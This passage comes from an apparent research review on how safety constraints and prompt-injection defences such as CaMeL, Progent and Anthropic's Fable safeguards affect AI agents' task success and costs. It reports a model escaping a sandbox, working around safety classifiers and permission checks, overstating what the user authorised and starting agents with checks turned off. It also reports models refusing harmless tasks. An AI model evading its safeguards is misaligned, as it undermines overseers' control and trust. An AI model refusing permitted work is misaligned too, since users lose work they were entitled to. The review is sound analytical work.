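An attacker who controlled the page could still make the second model return a wrong address, but could not add a step to the program.

In 2025 results quoted by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, GPT-4o with CaMeL completed 53.6% of AgentDojo tasks without an attack and 54.5% under attack, and no attack worked. The similar success rates make sense if outsiders can't change the agent's plan. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

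### The cost of planning before seeing the data

An ordinary agent reads a tool result and then decides what to do next. With CaMeL, the program must contain every possible next step before any data arrive. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this requirement caused most failures. Sometimes a tool's result showed that another action was needed, but the program had no step for it. In other cases, a tool returned data for a slightly different machine or period than the one requested, and the program continued with the wrong data.

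In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, which leaves CaMeL's planning model almost nothing to plan. CaMeL is an unsound constraint, as defined earlier, because it rules out some correct sequences of actions that an agent can discover only while working on the task.

Another part of the performance loss is easier to avoid. Unlike an ordinary agent, the planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output without having seen any, and AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't say what the output looks like. Peters-Gill and colleagues added a full description of each tool's output, as CaMeL's designers had also done. They found this necessary for reasonable performance and consider it a small job that a developer does once per set of tools. They didn't publish scores without the descriptions, so it's unclear how much the descriptions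 help.

The table below shows the 2026 results without attacks. The first five rows come from Ma and colleagues and the rest from Peters-Gill and colleagues, who divided the tools among several agents.

| Success without an attack (%) | No defence | CaMeL | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7 | 26.3 | −40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2 | 28.1 | −35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2 | 40.4 | −30 |
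| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2 | 52.6 | −25 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5 | 38.6 | −51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, multi-agent | 27.8 | 13.4 | −14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, multi-agent | 76.3 | 42.3 | −34 |
| GPT-4.1, multi-agent | 78.4 | 38.1 | −40 |
| GPT-5.5, multi-agent | 86.6 | 73.2 | −13 |
| Claude Fable 5, multi-agent | 91.1 | 84.4 | −7 |

Fable 5 refused many harmless requests, perhaps because it detected that the test was built around attacks, so its row covers only 45 tasks. With the refusals included, the model's score fell from 69.1% to 53.6%.

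Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that more capable models tend to lose less performance under CaMeL. Their two strongest models lost the least on these tasks, but the trend is inconsistent. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 lost 5 points while Fable 5 lost 21, about as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the other experiment, DeepSeek-v4-Flash had the best score without a defence and the largest loss.

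The effect also depends on the type of task. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost nothing on the travel tasks, but their Slack scores fell from 95% to 43% and 24%, respectively. Ma and colleagues classify 13 of the 20 travel tasks as fully specified by the user's request. Most Slack tasks depend on details in messages or web pages, so planning in advance should hurt most there. Weaker models had trouble even with well-specified requests, and GPT-4o-mini's travel score fell from 65% to 10%.

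#### Closing a gap between agents

Using CaMeL in every agent doesn't fully protect a team of agents. One agent can copy text from a web page into its instructions to another, and the second agent's planning model then treats that text as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues built an extension, multi-CaMeL, that makes agents pass such text separately, as data that the planning model can't read.

This removed the last few successful attacks, which had made up 0.2% of attacked runs on average. Fable 5 lost no further points on the 45 tasks, but GPT-5.5 lost another 7, GPT-4.1 another 13 and Gemini 2.5 Pro another 15. For GPT-4.1, that is a large loss for eliminating attacks that worked in 0.5% of runs, unless a single success would be very damaging. The benchmark can't settle whether the trade-off is worthwhile, because its attacks are fairly weak. They never worked on GPT-5.5 even without a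 defence, but the researchers point out that attacks in a large public competition succeeded against every leading model tested.

### The cost of the security policies

The multi-agent experiments used CaMeL without any security policies, so those losses come from fixing the plan in advance and keeping the data separate. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured the policies' additional effect in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*. They ran the 16 banking tasks three times each, with the policy checks off and on, and compared CaMeL with their own agent, Randori.

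| Banking tasks, no attack (%) | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Randori, policy checks on | 75.0 | 64.6 |

Turning on the checks nearly halved CaMeL's success because they also blocked actions that users had asked for. For example, if a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, a policy that lets only trusted data determine a payment will block it, because the file is untrusted.

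The results of Ma and colleagues fit this explanation. With CaMeL, all five of their models completed six or seven of the 16 banking tasks, including DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which completed 15 without a defence. Because models of such different ability scored about the same, the limit probably comes from the policies, since even a better planner can't take the correct action when a rule forbids it.

A similar system, TypeGuard, completed 15 of the 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them, according to Garby and colleagues. Its designers argue that many of these tasks require sending data where no secure policy would allow it to go, and suggest asking the user for confirmation.

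#### An agent that practises first

Randori recovers some of the lost success in two ways. First, the planning model tests its program in a simulated environment, where it can safely see error messages and fix mistakes before the program runs on real data. Second, the program can "endorse" a piece of untrusted data, which means treating it as trusted for a stated purpose. For the bill, it could endorse the payee and amount in the file. The model writes these endorsements before it sees any real data, so an outsider can't use that data to make it add one.

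Endorsement accounts for much of the result. Without it, task success fell from 75.0% to 62.5% for a third model, Qwen3.7-plus, and from 64.6% to 54.2% for MiMo-v2.5. Endorsement also weakens the protection slightly. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both in a task where the user told the agent to read a file and make a payment according to its instructions. An outsider had changed the file, and the agent endorsed its contents. Blocking endorsement stopped the attack, but it would also stop the agent from following instructions in an unaltered file.

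Garby and colleagues report that Randori keeps baseline success with its checks always on, but their baseline is CaMeL without policy checks, whose success is already reduced by planning in advance. They didn't run an undefended agent. The 95% confidence intervals also extend about 20 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a large difference. Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, which makes the comparison with the fully checked version less even than it looks. A company that wanted to copy the practice phase would need a realistic simulation of its own tools. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can do much better than 37.5% on these tasks with some enforcement on, provided the policies have a way to permit what the user requested.

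### Fewer permissions and fewer tools

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access it needs for its current task. Progent applies this to agents by using the user's request to derive a policy on which tool calls to allow. It updates the policy during the run. DRIFT also restricts an agent to tool calls planned from the request, and uses a language model to look for conflicting instructions. ROPE instead checks whether the values in a sensitive call, such as the recipient of a payment, can be traced to the user.

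Ma and colleagues tested all three on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose 60 tasks are more open-ended and involve GitHub, online shopping and everyday errands.

| Success without an attack (%) | No defence | Progent | DRIFT | ROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 66.7 | 63.2 | 49.1 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, AgentDojo | 63.2 | 57.9 | 66.7 | 59.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn | 46.7 | 6.7 | 18.3 | 43.3 |
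| Gemini 2.5 Flash, AgentDyn | 36.7 | 1.7 | 18.3 | 25.0 |

Progent reduced task completion much more on AgentDyn than on AgentDojo. On AgentDojo, the five models completed two to six fewer tasks with Progent, a drop of 3.5 to 10.6 points. On AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini fell from 28 completed tasks to 4, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 22 to 1. These are single runs, but a loss of more than 20 tasks out of 60 is too large to be noise.

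Vague requests explain some of this. If the user says only that a colleague has emailed about updating a repository, the request justifies permitting only reading, and Ma and colleagues note that Progent and DRIFT often allow only read-only tools in such cases. But Progent also reduced both models' scores to zero on the 20 shopping tasks, eight of which the same researchers classify as fully specified, including one that asks for a password change. So the policies were probably too narrow even for some clear requests, perhaps because they left out a tool needed for an intermediate step.

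ROPE kept much more of the agents' success on AgentDyn. It restricts where important values may come from but lets the agent choose its tools, which may suit tasks whose steps are hard to predict. Some of the researchers behind AutoDojo also built ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

Least privilege can apply to data as well as tools. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a "minimizer", a language model that removes information from a tool call if the tool doesn't seem to need it. GPT-4o's task success rate on AgentDojo fell from 83.0% to 70.0% without an attack and from 60.9% to 54.9% under attack. The minimizer reduced the attack success rate from 34.2% to 13.4%, but it often removed details the task required.

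None of these results shows how having fewer tools alone affects an agent. In principle, a shorter list of tools could help by leaving fewer wrong choices. AgentDojo includes a tool filter that limits the agent to tools selected for the task. Bhagwatkar and colleagues list a score of 73.1% for GPT-4o with this filter, but their table seems to combine results from different runs, so the score without a defence isn't a fair comparison.

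The closest thing to a direct test comes from Peters-Gill and colleagues. Before adding any defence, they divided AgentDojo's tools among specialist agents under a coordinator. Instead of one agent with 28 travel tools, for example, there were four agents with 5 to 9 each. Average success across five models barely changed, from 71.0% to 71.7%. The weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, gained 5 points, as one would expect if long lists confuse weak models, but that is only five tasks out of 97. The team could also still use every tool, and the added work of coordination could have cancelled out a small benefit from shorter lists.

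## Evidence from deployed systems

Companies that deploy agents seldom compare the same agent with and without a constraint, as researchers can when they test a defence on AgentDojo. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in use or on trial, and 15 of the teams had no set of test tasks with known answers. Evidence from real use therefore consists mostly of surveys, vendors' figures and before-and-after stories. It can show which constraints companies choose and what goes wrong with them, but rarely how the same agent would have performed without them.

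### What companies build, and why

Pan and colleagues also surveyed 306 people who build agents and based their main results on the 86 whose systems were in use or on trial. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five.

Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model works out how to do each task but can't change the sequence. Another agent investigates faults in a live system that it can read but not modify, and writes reports for engineers. Only one team let its agent explore freely, inside a sandbox and with automatic checks on the results.

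The teams mainly wanted reliability. They reported that agents make more mistakes on complex jobs and plan differently from one run to the next. A step limit might help because errors accumulate. If each step has a 95% chance of being right and the agent never corrects itself, its first ten steps will all be right about 60% of the time, but its first thirty only about 21% of the time. A person who checks the work after ten steps can catch an error before the agent builds on it. The improvement then comes partly from that person's work, so it doesn't show that the constraint made the agent itself more capable.

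The survey's results could mean that constrained agents work better, or that companies refuse to deploy any other kind. Suppose 100 teams build constrained agents that complete 60% of their tasks, and 100 others build unconstrained agents that complete 70%. If managers approve 50 of the constrained agents and 5 of the unconstrained ones, a survey of deployed systems will find that 91% are constrained, even though the constraints lowered performance.

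The interviews support the second claim more than the first. Five teams said that the security and compliance requirements of existing systems had limited what their agent could do or where they could use it. Pan and colleagues also conclude that organisations deliberately give up capability in exchange for control, which would make little sense if the constraints helped agents complete more tasks. Research prototypes took many more steps than deployed agents, but that fits either claim, since teams may have cut back autonomy because they saw it fail or because nobody would approve it.

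These are builders' own accounts, mostly from the Americas and probably weighted towards the researchers' professional contacts. They date from April to November 2025, when the teams used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4.1. Step limits that suited those models may be too tight for current ones.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic offers one model in two versions, which is much closer to a controlled comparison. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the current pair as the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic divided the two previous releases, 5 and 5.1, the same way. According to the *System Card* for version 5.1 (Anthropic, 2026), the weights are identical, so the safeguards that separate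 the two versions are external constraints.

The safeguards rely on classifiers, small AI systems that check for requests and outputs in the restricted areas. When a classifier flags one, a less capable model from the Opus series takes over, so a block needn't end the task.

The clearest difference in scores comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 long tasks in areas such as physics simulation, formal proofs and computational biology. Vellum, a software company, reproduces Anthropic's results:

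| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 60.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0 |

Anthropic attributes the 5.1-point gap between Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 to tasks in which the cybersecurity safeguards intervened. The developer and blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that none of the tasks is about cybersecurity, so the safeguards presumably intervened by mistake.

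paddo also calls the gap real because the standard error is only about two points per model. That is a little too confident. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points, and a gap of 5.1 is less than twice that. Anthropic's explanation makes it unlikely that chance produced the whole gap, but the true cost could be several points higher or lower. Anthropic also says that the test used earlier, less precise safeguards, so the released version may lose less.

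#### Why the fallback matters

The formula b × (r − s) applies here too, with r as the success rate after the weaker model takes over. A safeguard triggered this fallback in 20.9% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench runs, according to Digital Applied (2026). Yet Fable 5 scored only slightly below Mythos 5 on most coding tests. With b at 20.9%, a one-point loss would mean the weaker model was only about 5 percentage points less likely than Mythos 5 to finish those runs. If the safeguard had stopped the agent instead, and Mythos 5 would have completed half of those runs, the loss would have been more than 10 points.

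Benchmark scores can exclude this benefit. On two other benchmarks, OSWorld and AutomationBench, Anthropic gave Fable a zero for every task in which the safeguards intervened. Those scores probably overstate the practical loss, because a customer whose task passes to Opus might still get a useful result.

The comparison can measure how much the safeguards reduce the model's performance, but not how much they help. Terminal-Bench tasks are legitimate work, so the classifiers have no misuse to stop, and they aren't designed to correct the model's mistakes.

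Handing work to a weaker model can also make the system less safe in some respects. In one of Anthropic's attack tests, the safeguards sent 64% of requests to a fallback model. Every successful attack involved a fallback response, and none of the 2,826 responses from Fable 5.1 itself led to one. The classifiers select the most suspicious requests, so the fallback models probably faced harder attacks, and the results don't show how Fable would have handled them. But paddo also quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 on its own scores a little better on alignment than Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks, because a fallback model sometimes complies with a request that Mythos would have refused.

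#### How often the safeguards block harmless requests

Anthropic has reduced false blocks. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, then rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the August 2026 update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. For version 5.1, the company reported about 60% fewer false positives from the cybersecurity safeguards and about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code.

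These figures are reductions, so they don't show how often fallbacks still occur. An 85% cut leaves 15 fallbacks per thousand requests if there were 100 before, but 150 if there were 1,000. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the original safeguards fired on roughly 5% of ordinary queries. This figure is one reviewer's rough estimate and includes a separate safeguard for work on advanced AI models.

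An overall rate also doesn't show how much more the safeguards affect some users than others. After the August update, Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists couldn't yet use Fable 5 for their research. A company that writes accounting software might hardly notice the same safeguards.

Trained refusals seem to account for little of the blocking of harmless requests. In Anthropic's safety tests, the model behind Fable 5 rarely refused harmless prompts. Version 5.1 also rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but its external safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at cyberattacks.

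Outside researchers can't easily check how much these constraints reduce capability. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, argues that a score without the classifiers describes a product the public can't use, while a score with them may go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts the classifiers.

#### What customers would have had instead

The safeguards are also relevant to the claim that only constrained agents get deployed. Anthropic says the broad biology block let it release Fable 5 weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for better classifiers. The LessWrong review argues that without Fable, most customers would have had Opus, because they could never have had Mythos.

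On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored about 5 points lower than Mythos 5.1 because of its safeguards, but still 3.5 points higher than Opus 5. Safeguards can therefore make a model less capable while giving customers a more capable model than they would otherwise have. However, the 3.5-point lead is small enough to be partly chance, and Fable costs more. Anthropic decides which versions to release, so its account describes one company's decision and doesn't prove that an unconstrained version could not have been sold.

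### Permission prompts and sandboxes

Coding agents often ask their user's permission before running a command. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites an Anthropic engineering article reporting that users approve 93% of these prompts. Most prompts therefore interrupt the work without changing what the agent does. The figure doesn't distinguish between users who read the requests and judged them safe and users who clicked "yes" out of habit. If users approve out of habit, the prompts slow the work and provide little protection.

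A sandbox can replace many permission prompts with one boundary. If the agent can't reach anything valuable, it can try commands without asking about each one. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, the one team that let its agent explore freely did so inside a sandbox, possibly for this reason. The case shows how restricting an agent's access can allow it more freedom to act, but not whether the agent completed more work than it would have with prompts.

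However, external constraints have to hold to be effective, and models sometimes get around them. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in a sandbox to read files beyond it, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use also found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task.

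Such cases make the recovery rate harder to interpret. An agent that gets around a block and completes its task appears to have recovered, and the raw success rate goes up. The compliant success rate stays the same only if someone notices the workaround.

### One developer's log of 118 failures

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's study follows one set of constraints in daily use. The developer kept job applications, language study and personal administration in one collection of text files. Three AI agent tools edited these files for six weeks. Whenever an agent made a mistake that might recur, the developer recorded it and often added a written rule or an automatic check.

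Of the 118 failures in the log, 48 were out-of-date statements in the documentation and 20 were wrong facts. Only 6 were destructive or risky actions. The same kind of failure recurred after a fix in 39 cases and didn't recur in 8. The outcome of the other 71 is unknown, often because less than a week had passed. Fifty-seven of the fixes corrected a document without adding a constraint, so the low number of confirmed successes doesn't mean that the constraints failed.

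In 74 Claude Code sessions, a gate inspected every command before it ran. It blocked 13 of 19 commands to delete whole folders and all 4 attempts to overwrite the shared history of the files. These counts don't show how many blocked commands would have done damage, or whether the agents went on to finish their tasks.

The constraints also caused failures of their own:

- The gate searched for forbidden text, so it blocked a harmless edit that only quoted a forbidden command. The same false block happened again weeks later.
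- To keep agents from editing old copies, the developer had the files synchronise automatically every few minutes. This temporarily set aside unsaved changes 197 times, and some of these events created conflicts while an agent was working.
- A written rule told agents to postpone inessential work when a deadline was close. During later tests, the computer's clock made old deadlines look imminent, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined the task in 7 of 30 runs.

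The gate also missed things. It recognised a command that discards unsaved work, but not the same command with an extra option in front.

#### Replaying old failures

Those 30 runs were the closest the study came to a controlled experiment. For each of five fixes, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi made two copies of the files as they stood before the fix, added the fix to one copy, and gave Sonnet 5.5 the original task three times in each copy.

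| Past failure | Fix | Failures without fix | Failures with fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving old counts in the documentation | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that had since changed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a forbidden dash in a letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Discarding unsaved work | Gate | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The deadline rule made the agent decline the fifth task (estimating how long a job would take) in all six runs. The same rule is why the first row is missing its third run.

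In a small example of recovery, the check on old counts rejected the agent's first attempt and showed which lines were wrong and what the right number was. The agent then corrected all the wrong lines. With so few runs, this could still be luck (p = 0.10).

The other three fixes made no difference because the failures didn't happen even without them. Newer models may no longer make those mistakes, but the original failures involved different models, and the reconstructed tasks may have lacked whatever triggered them. The agent never tried the command the gate was meant to block, so the results don't show that the gate is useless.

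Constraints that are no longer needed can accumulate. The rules in the collection grew from 4,921 to 15,122 words in 41 days, even though the developer cut them by a third during that time. The 30 runs testing whether old rules still mattered cost about $3.55 and took about ten minutes in total.

### Companies that removed their constraints

Two companies describe loosening constraints on their agents as models improved. The agents answer questions about business data by writing SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

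Alation, a data-software company, recalls in *Delete All the Code* that the models it tried in 2021 invented column names and wrote queries that didn't run. It had more success with a form of error pruning, in which the model could only choose from ready-made measures and categories that software then combined into a query. Alation later replaced its system of several agents with a simpler one. The company has an interest in presenting its current product as an improvement, and the models improved over the same years, so this account can't isolate the effect of either the early constraint or its removal.

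Vercel, a company that sells tools for building software, gives a more specific account. Its internal data agent, d0, originally had 18 specialised tools and detailed instructions. Vercel replaced the tools with one that runs commands and let Claude Opus 4.5 browse the files describing the company's data. ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025) reports these results:

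- success rose from 80% to 100%
- the agent worked 3.5 times as fast
- it used 37% fewer tokens and 42% fewer steps

The newsletter *Agent harnesses, LangChain course, 80/20 for agent tools* quotes Vercel's explanation that the old design constrained the model's reasoning and summarised information the model could have read itself. This explanation fits the reduced-search mechanism.

The size of the gain is hard to judge. Going from 80% to 100% could mean one more correct answer out of five or twenty more out of a hundred. Vercel also changed the tools, the instructions and the agent's access to information at the same time. It uses the story to promote its kit for building agents, and companies are more likely to publish a redesign that worked than one that failed.

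Replacing 18 narrow tools with a general command tool gave Vercel's agent more freedom, because the general tool allows many more actions. The result is evidence against prescribing how an agent should work, not evidence for giving it fewer permissions. The agent could still only read the database, which protected Vercel's data. That constraint is sound for an agent that answers questions, since none of its tasks requires changing a record.

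## What the evidence means for companies' incentives to adopt safety controls

Keeping its data agent's access read-only was an easy decision for Vercel, because that constraint cost it nothing. Many controls do cost something, and part of what they prevent is harm to other people. A company's gain from a control, per task, is roughly:

- V × (change in raw success) + k × L × (violations prevented) − extra running cost

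Here V is what a completed task is worth to the company, L is the total harm an average violation does, and k is the share of that harm the company pays for.

If a control raises raw success, the company gains even when k is zero. The airline gates that helped GPT-5.2 are an example, because an airline would want them even if wrongful cancellations did it no other harm.

Other controls raise only compliant success. The retail gate in *NOMOS*, for example, barely changed raw success but raised compliant success by about 7 points under the stricter reading of the policy. Whether that gain is worth paying for depends on k. A shop that sends a refund to the wrong account probably bears the whole loss. If its agent reads out a customer's order to a stranger, the customer bears most of the harm, unless they sue or take their business elsewhere.

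Companies have the least incentive to adopt controls that protect outsiders or guard against rare disasters, such as Anthropic's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. For example, a hypothetical company worth $50 million might have an agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of doing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100,000 a year, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $5,000. A control that prevented the damage for $20,000 a year would be worth the money to society but not to the company. Making the company fully liable wouldn't change this, because it couldn't pay for all the damage. The company also wouldn't learn much from experience, because it would probably never see the disaster.

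### What Soteria costs

The Soteria paper, by He and colleagues, reports the average cost of model calls per task, so the calculation can be done for Soteria, their system of checked plans and gates. The paper compares Soteria with AgentSpec, an ordinary rule checker.

| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cost per task | Compliant success | Cost per compliant success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no guardrail | $0.318 | 52.0% | $0.61 |
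| Airline, AgentSpec | $0.344 | 56.0% | $0.61 |
| Airline, Soteria | $0.796 | 88.0% | $0.90 |
| Retail, no guardrail | $0.370 | 46.5% | $0.80 |
| Retail, AgentSpec | $0.382 | 37.7% | $1.01 |
| Retail, Soteria | $0.640 | 90.4% | $0.71 |
| Toolathlon, no guardrail | $0.972 | 11.6% | $8.38 |
| Toolathlon, Soteria | $0.431 | 18.6% | $2.32 |

Soteria is expensive in conversations because it writes a new plan at each turn. Toolathlon's jobs need only one plan each, and Soteria more than halved the cost per task on them. It completed fewer of those jobs overall, but its cost per raw success was still lower ($2.32 against $3.22).

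On airline tasks, Soteria makes each compliant success dearer, so the case for it rests partly on what violations cost. The unguarded agent committed 11 violations in 50 tasks, or 0.22 per task, and Soteria none. If each violation costs the company v dollars, the two are equally expensive per compliant success when:

- (0.318 + 0.22v) / 0.52 = 0.796 / 0.88

This gives v ≈ $0.69. Most violations were probably skipped checks that cost nobody anything, but one wrongful $300 refund per 430 violations would reach that average. If the company pays only a tenth of the harm, the average violation must do $6.90 of damage for Soteria to break even.

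Cost per success leaves out the value of the additional successes, though. Per airline task, Soteria cost $0.478 more and prevented 0.22 violations, and it raised raw success by 24 percentage points. By the formula above, it pays when 0.24V + 0.22v is more than $0.478. If violations cost nothing, a completed task must be worth at least $1.99, which seems low for a request that an employee would otherwise have to handle.

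Someone also has to write the rules, which took He and colleagues a few hours for each benchmark. If that work costs $1,000 and a completed task is worth $5, an airline would recover the money after about 1,400 requests, though a small travel agency might need years to do so.

A control can also substitute for a better model. With Soteria, the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 70.0% compliant success on airline tasks at $0.132 per task, and 56.1% on retail tasks at $0.195. Both rates were higher than those of unguarded Opus, at about half the price or less.

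All of this depends on the unguarded scores, which come from single runs at low reasoning effort and look unusually low in retail. If unguarded Opus's compliant success rate in retail had been just over 52% at the same price, it would have been the cheaper option per success.

### What companies do in practice

Fear of what agents might do is a major obstacle to using them. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), a survey of about 500 organisations, found that nearly two thirds named security and risk concerns as the top barrier to scaling up agents. In a Ponemon Institute survey described by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, 43% of respondents gave a lack of proper risk and security controls as a reason not to adopt agents. So a control can be worth buying simply because management won't approve the agent without it.

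Few companies say they have good controls on AI agents. About 30% of McKinsey's respondents reached the top two of four levels in governing agents. Of the 3,235 technology and business leaders Deloitte surveyed, 21% reported mature governance. In a survey covered by Fortune (2025), 39% of organisations were focusing on guardrails and governance frameworks. Companies were rating themselves, mostly on policies and procedures, so these figures don't show how many agents must pass a check before using a tool. McKinsey and Deloitte also sell advice on AI governance.

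One reason a company might skip a control that could pay for itself is that it doesn't know how to build it. Nearly 60% of McKinsey's respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as the main barrier to responsible-AI practices. Many teams also lack the test tasks they would need to detect a gain.

For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents at 12 organisations. They report that teams were sometimes reluctant to add safeguards that might constrain performance, even when they recognised the danger. One interviewee said that "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". Another described thousands of sub-agents that lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's home directory.

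In the follow-up survey of 80 builders, about 81% said it was effective to enforce high-risk constraints outside the prompt, for example by intercepting tool calls. Builders therefore seem to skip some controls they believe in. The interviews can't show how common this is, and 15 of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise attributes incidents to trade-offs between capability and security and to immature safety practices.

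Good governance doesn't necessarily make a company look more successful. University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* describes a survey by Sinch, a communications company, in which 74% of large enterprises, and 81% of those with mature governance, had withdrawn an agent after deploying it. The article attributes the higher rate to these companies noticing when something breaks. They may also run more agents or set stricter standards.

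#### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely check which controls an agent has. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched public documents on 30 widely used agents for eight kinds of safety information, such as guardrails, sandboxing and test results. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries (eight per agent). Nine agents had no documented guardrails, and 25 had no published results from internal safety tests. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it.

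An empty entry doesn't prove that a control is missing, because Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive corrections. But a company gets no credit from customers for a safeguard they can't see, which weakens its incentive to pay for one. The researchers also found that some developers published capability scores but no safety evaluations. The researchers call this a weak form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish general principles but disclose evidence selectively.

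### Liability, insurance and purchasing rules

Liability raises k by making a company pay for harm to others. But several companies may share responsibility for an agent. Staufer and colleagues describe platforms on which business customers build their own agents. The platform can't foresee every use and often leaves the guardrails to the customer, who can't inspect the model. Suppose a $10 control would prevent $16 of harm. If a court would split the damages equally, the control would save each company only $8, so neither would buy it alone.

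Insurance can weaken a company's incentive to add a gate. If a policy covers an agent's mistakes at the same premium with or without one, the insurer gets most of the benefit. Some companies may wrongly believe they have such cover. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies don't mention AI, which could leave claims in dispute.

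Insurers are increasingly excluding AI explicitly. In August they were preparing to do so, according to Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and most insured businesses hadn't checked theirs, according to Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*. An exclusion returns the loss to the company and so raises k, but a company that hasn't read the exclusion can't respond to it. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports a warning from John Doyle, CEO of the insurance broker Marsh, that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

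A specialist insurer could instead make controls part of the cover. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes cyber insurers rethinking their terms for agents. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), the startup Harbor plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad calls before they run and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Harbor would then have a strong reason to catch violations but less reason to avoid false blocks, because its client would lose the work when a valid task is blocked. The plan is too new to have produced evidence that insurance changes what companies install.

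Buyers can also demand controls, and there is a hint in the AI Agent Index that this works. Only five of the 30 agents had no documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, while ten had no documented AI safety framework. The difference may be because business customers often require compliance certificates before signing a contract. But these certificates mostly concern data security, so a company can hold one even if its agent makes mistakes such as cancelling the wrong tickets.

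### The safety tax and competitive races

The idea of a safety tax comes from debates about much more powerful AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in 2017 that aligning such a system, which means making it pursue what people want, would add significant development time. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* defines an alignment tax, also called a safety tax, as the additional cost of making AI aligned. In a 2020 talk, *Current work in AI alignment*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished getting developers to pay the tax from reducing it through research. For a company that adds a gate to someone else's model, a legal requirement would be an example of the first approach, and a cheaper gate or one with fewer false blocks would be an example of the second.

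If safety controls reduce performance, competition can discourage companies from adopting them. In an influential 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, described in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), the developer with the highest score wins the race, and its level of safety determines the chance of avoiding disaster. Each developer can improve its odds of winning by cutting safety, which pushes its rivals to do the same. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes the same conflict, with careful developers bearing a cost while careless ones move faster. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), developers undervalue waiting because they fear coming second. The paper cites the closure of safety teams at AI companies as evidence that companies are minimising what they give up for safety, though they can close a team for other reasons.

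These predictions depend on the assumption that safety is costly. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, made the size of the tax adjustable. A developer spends computing power x on performance and y on safety, which gives:

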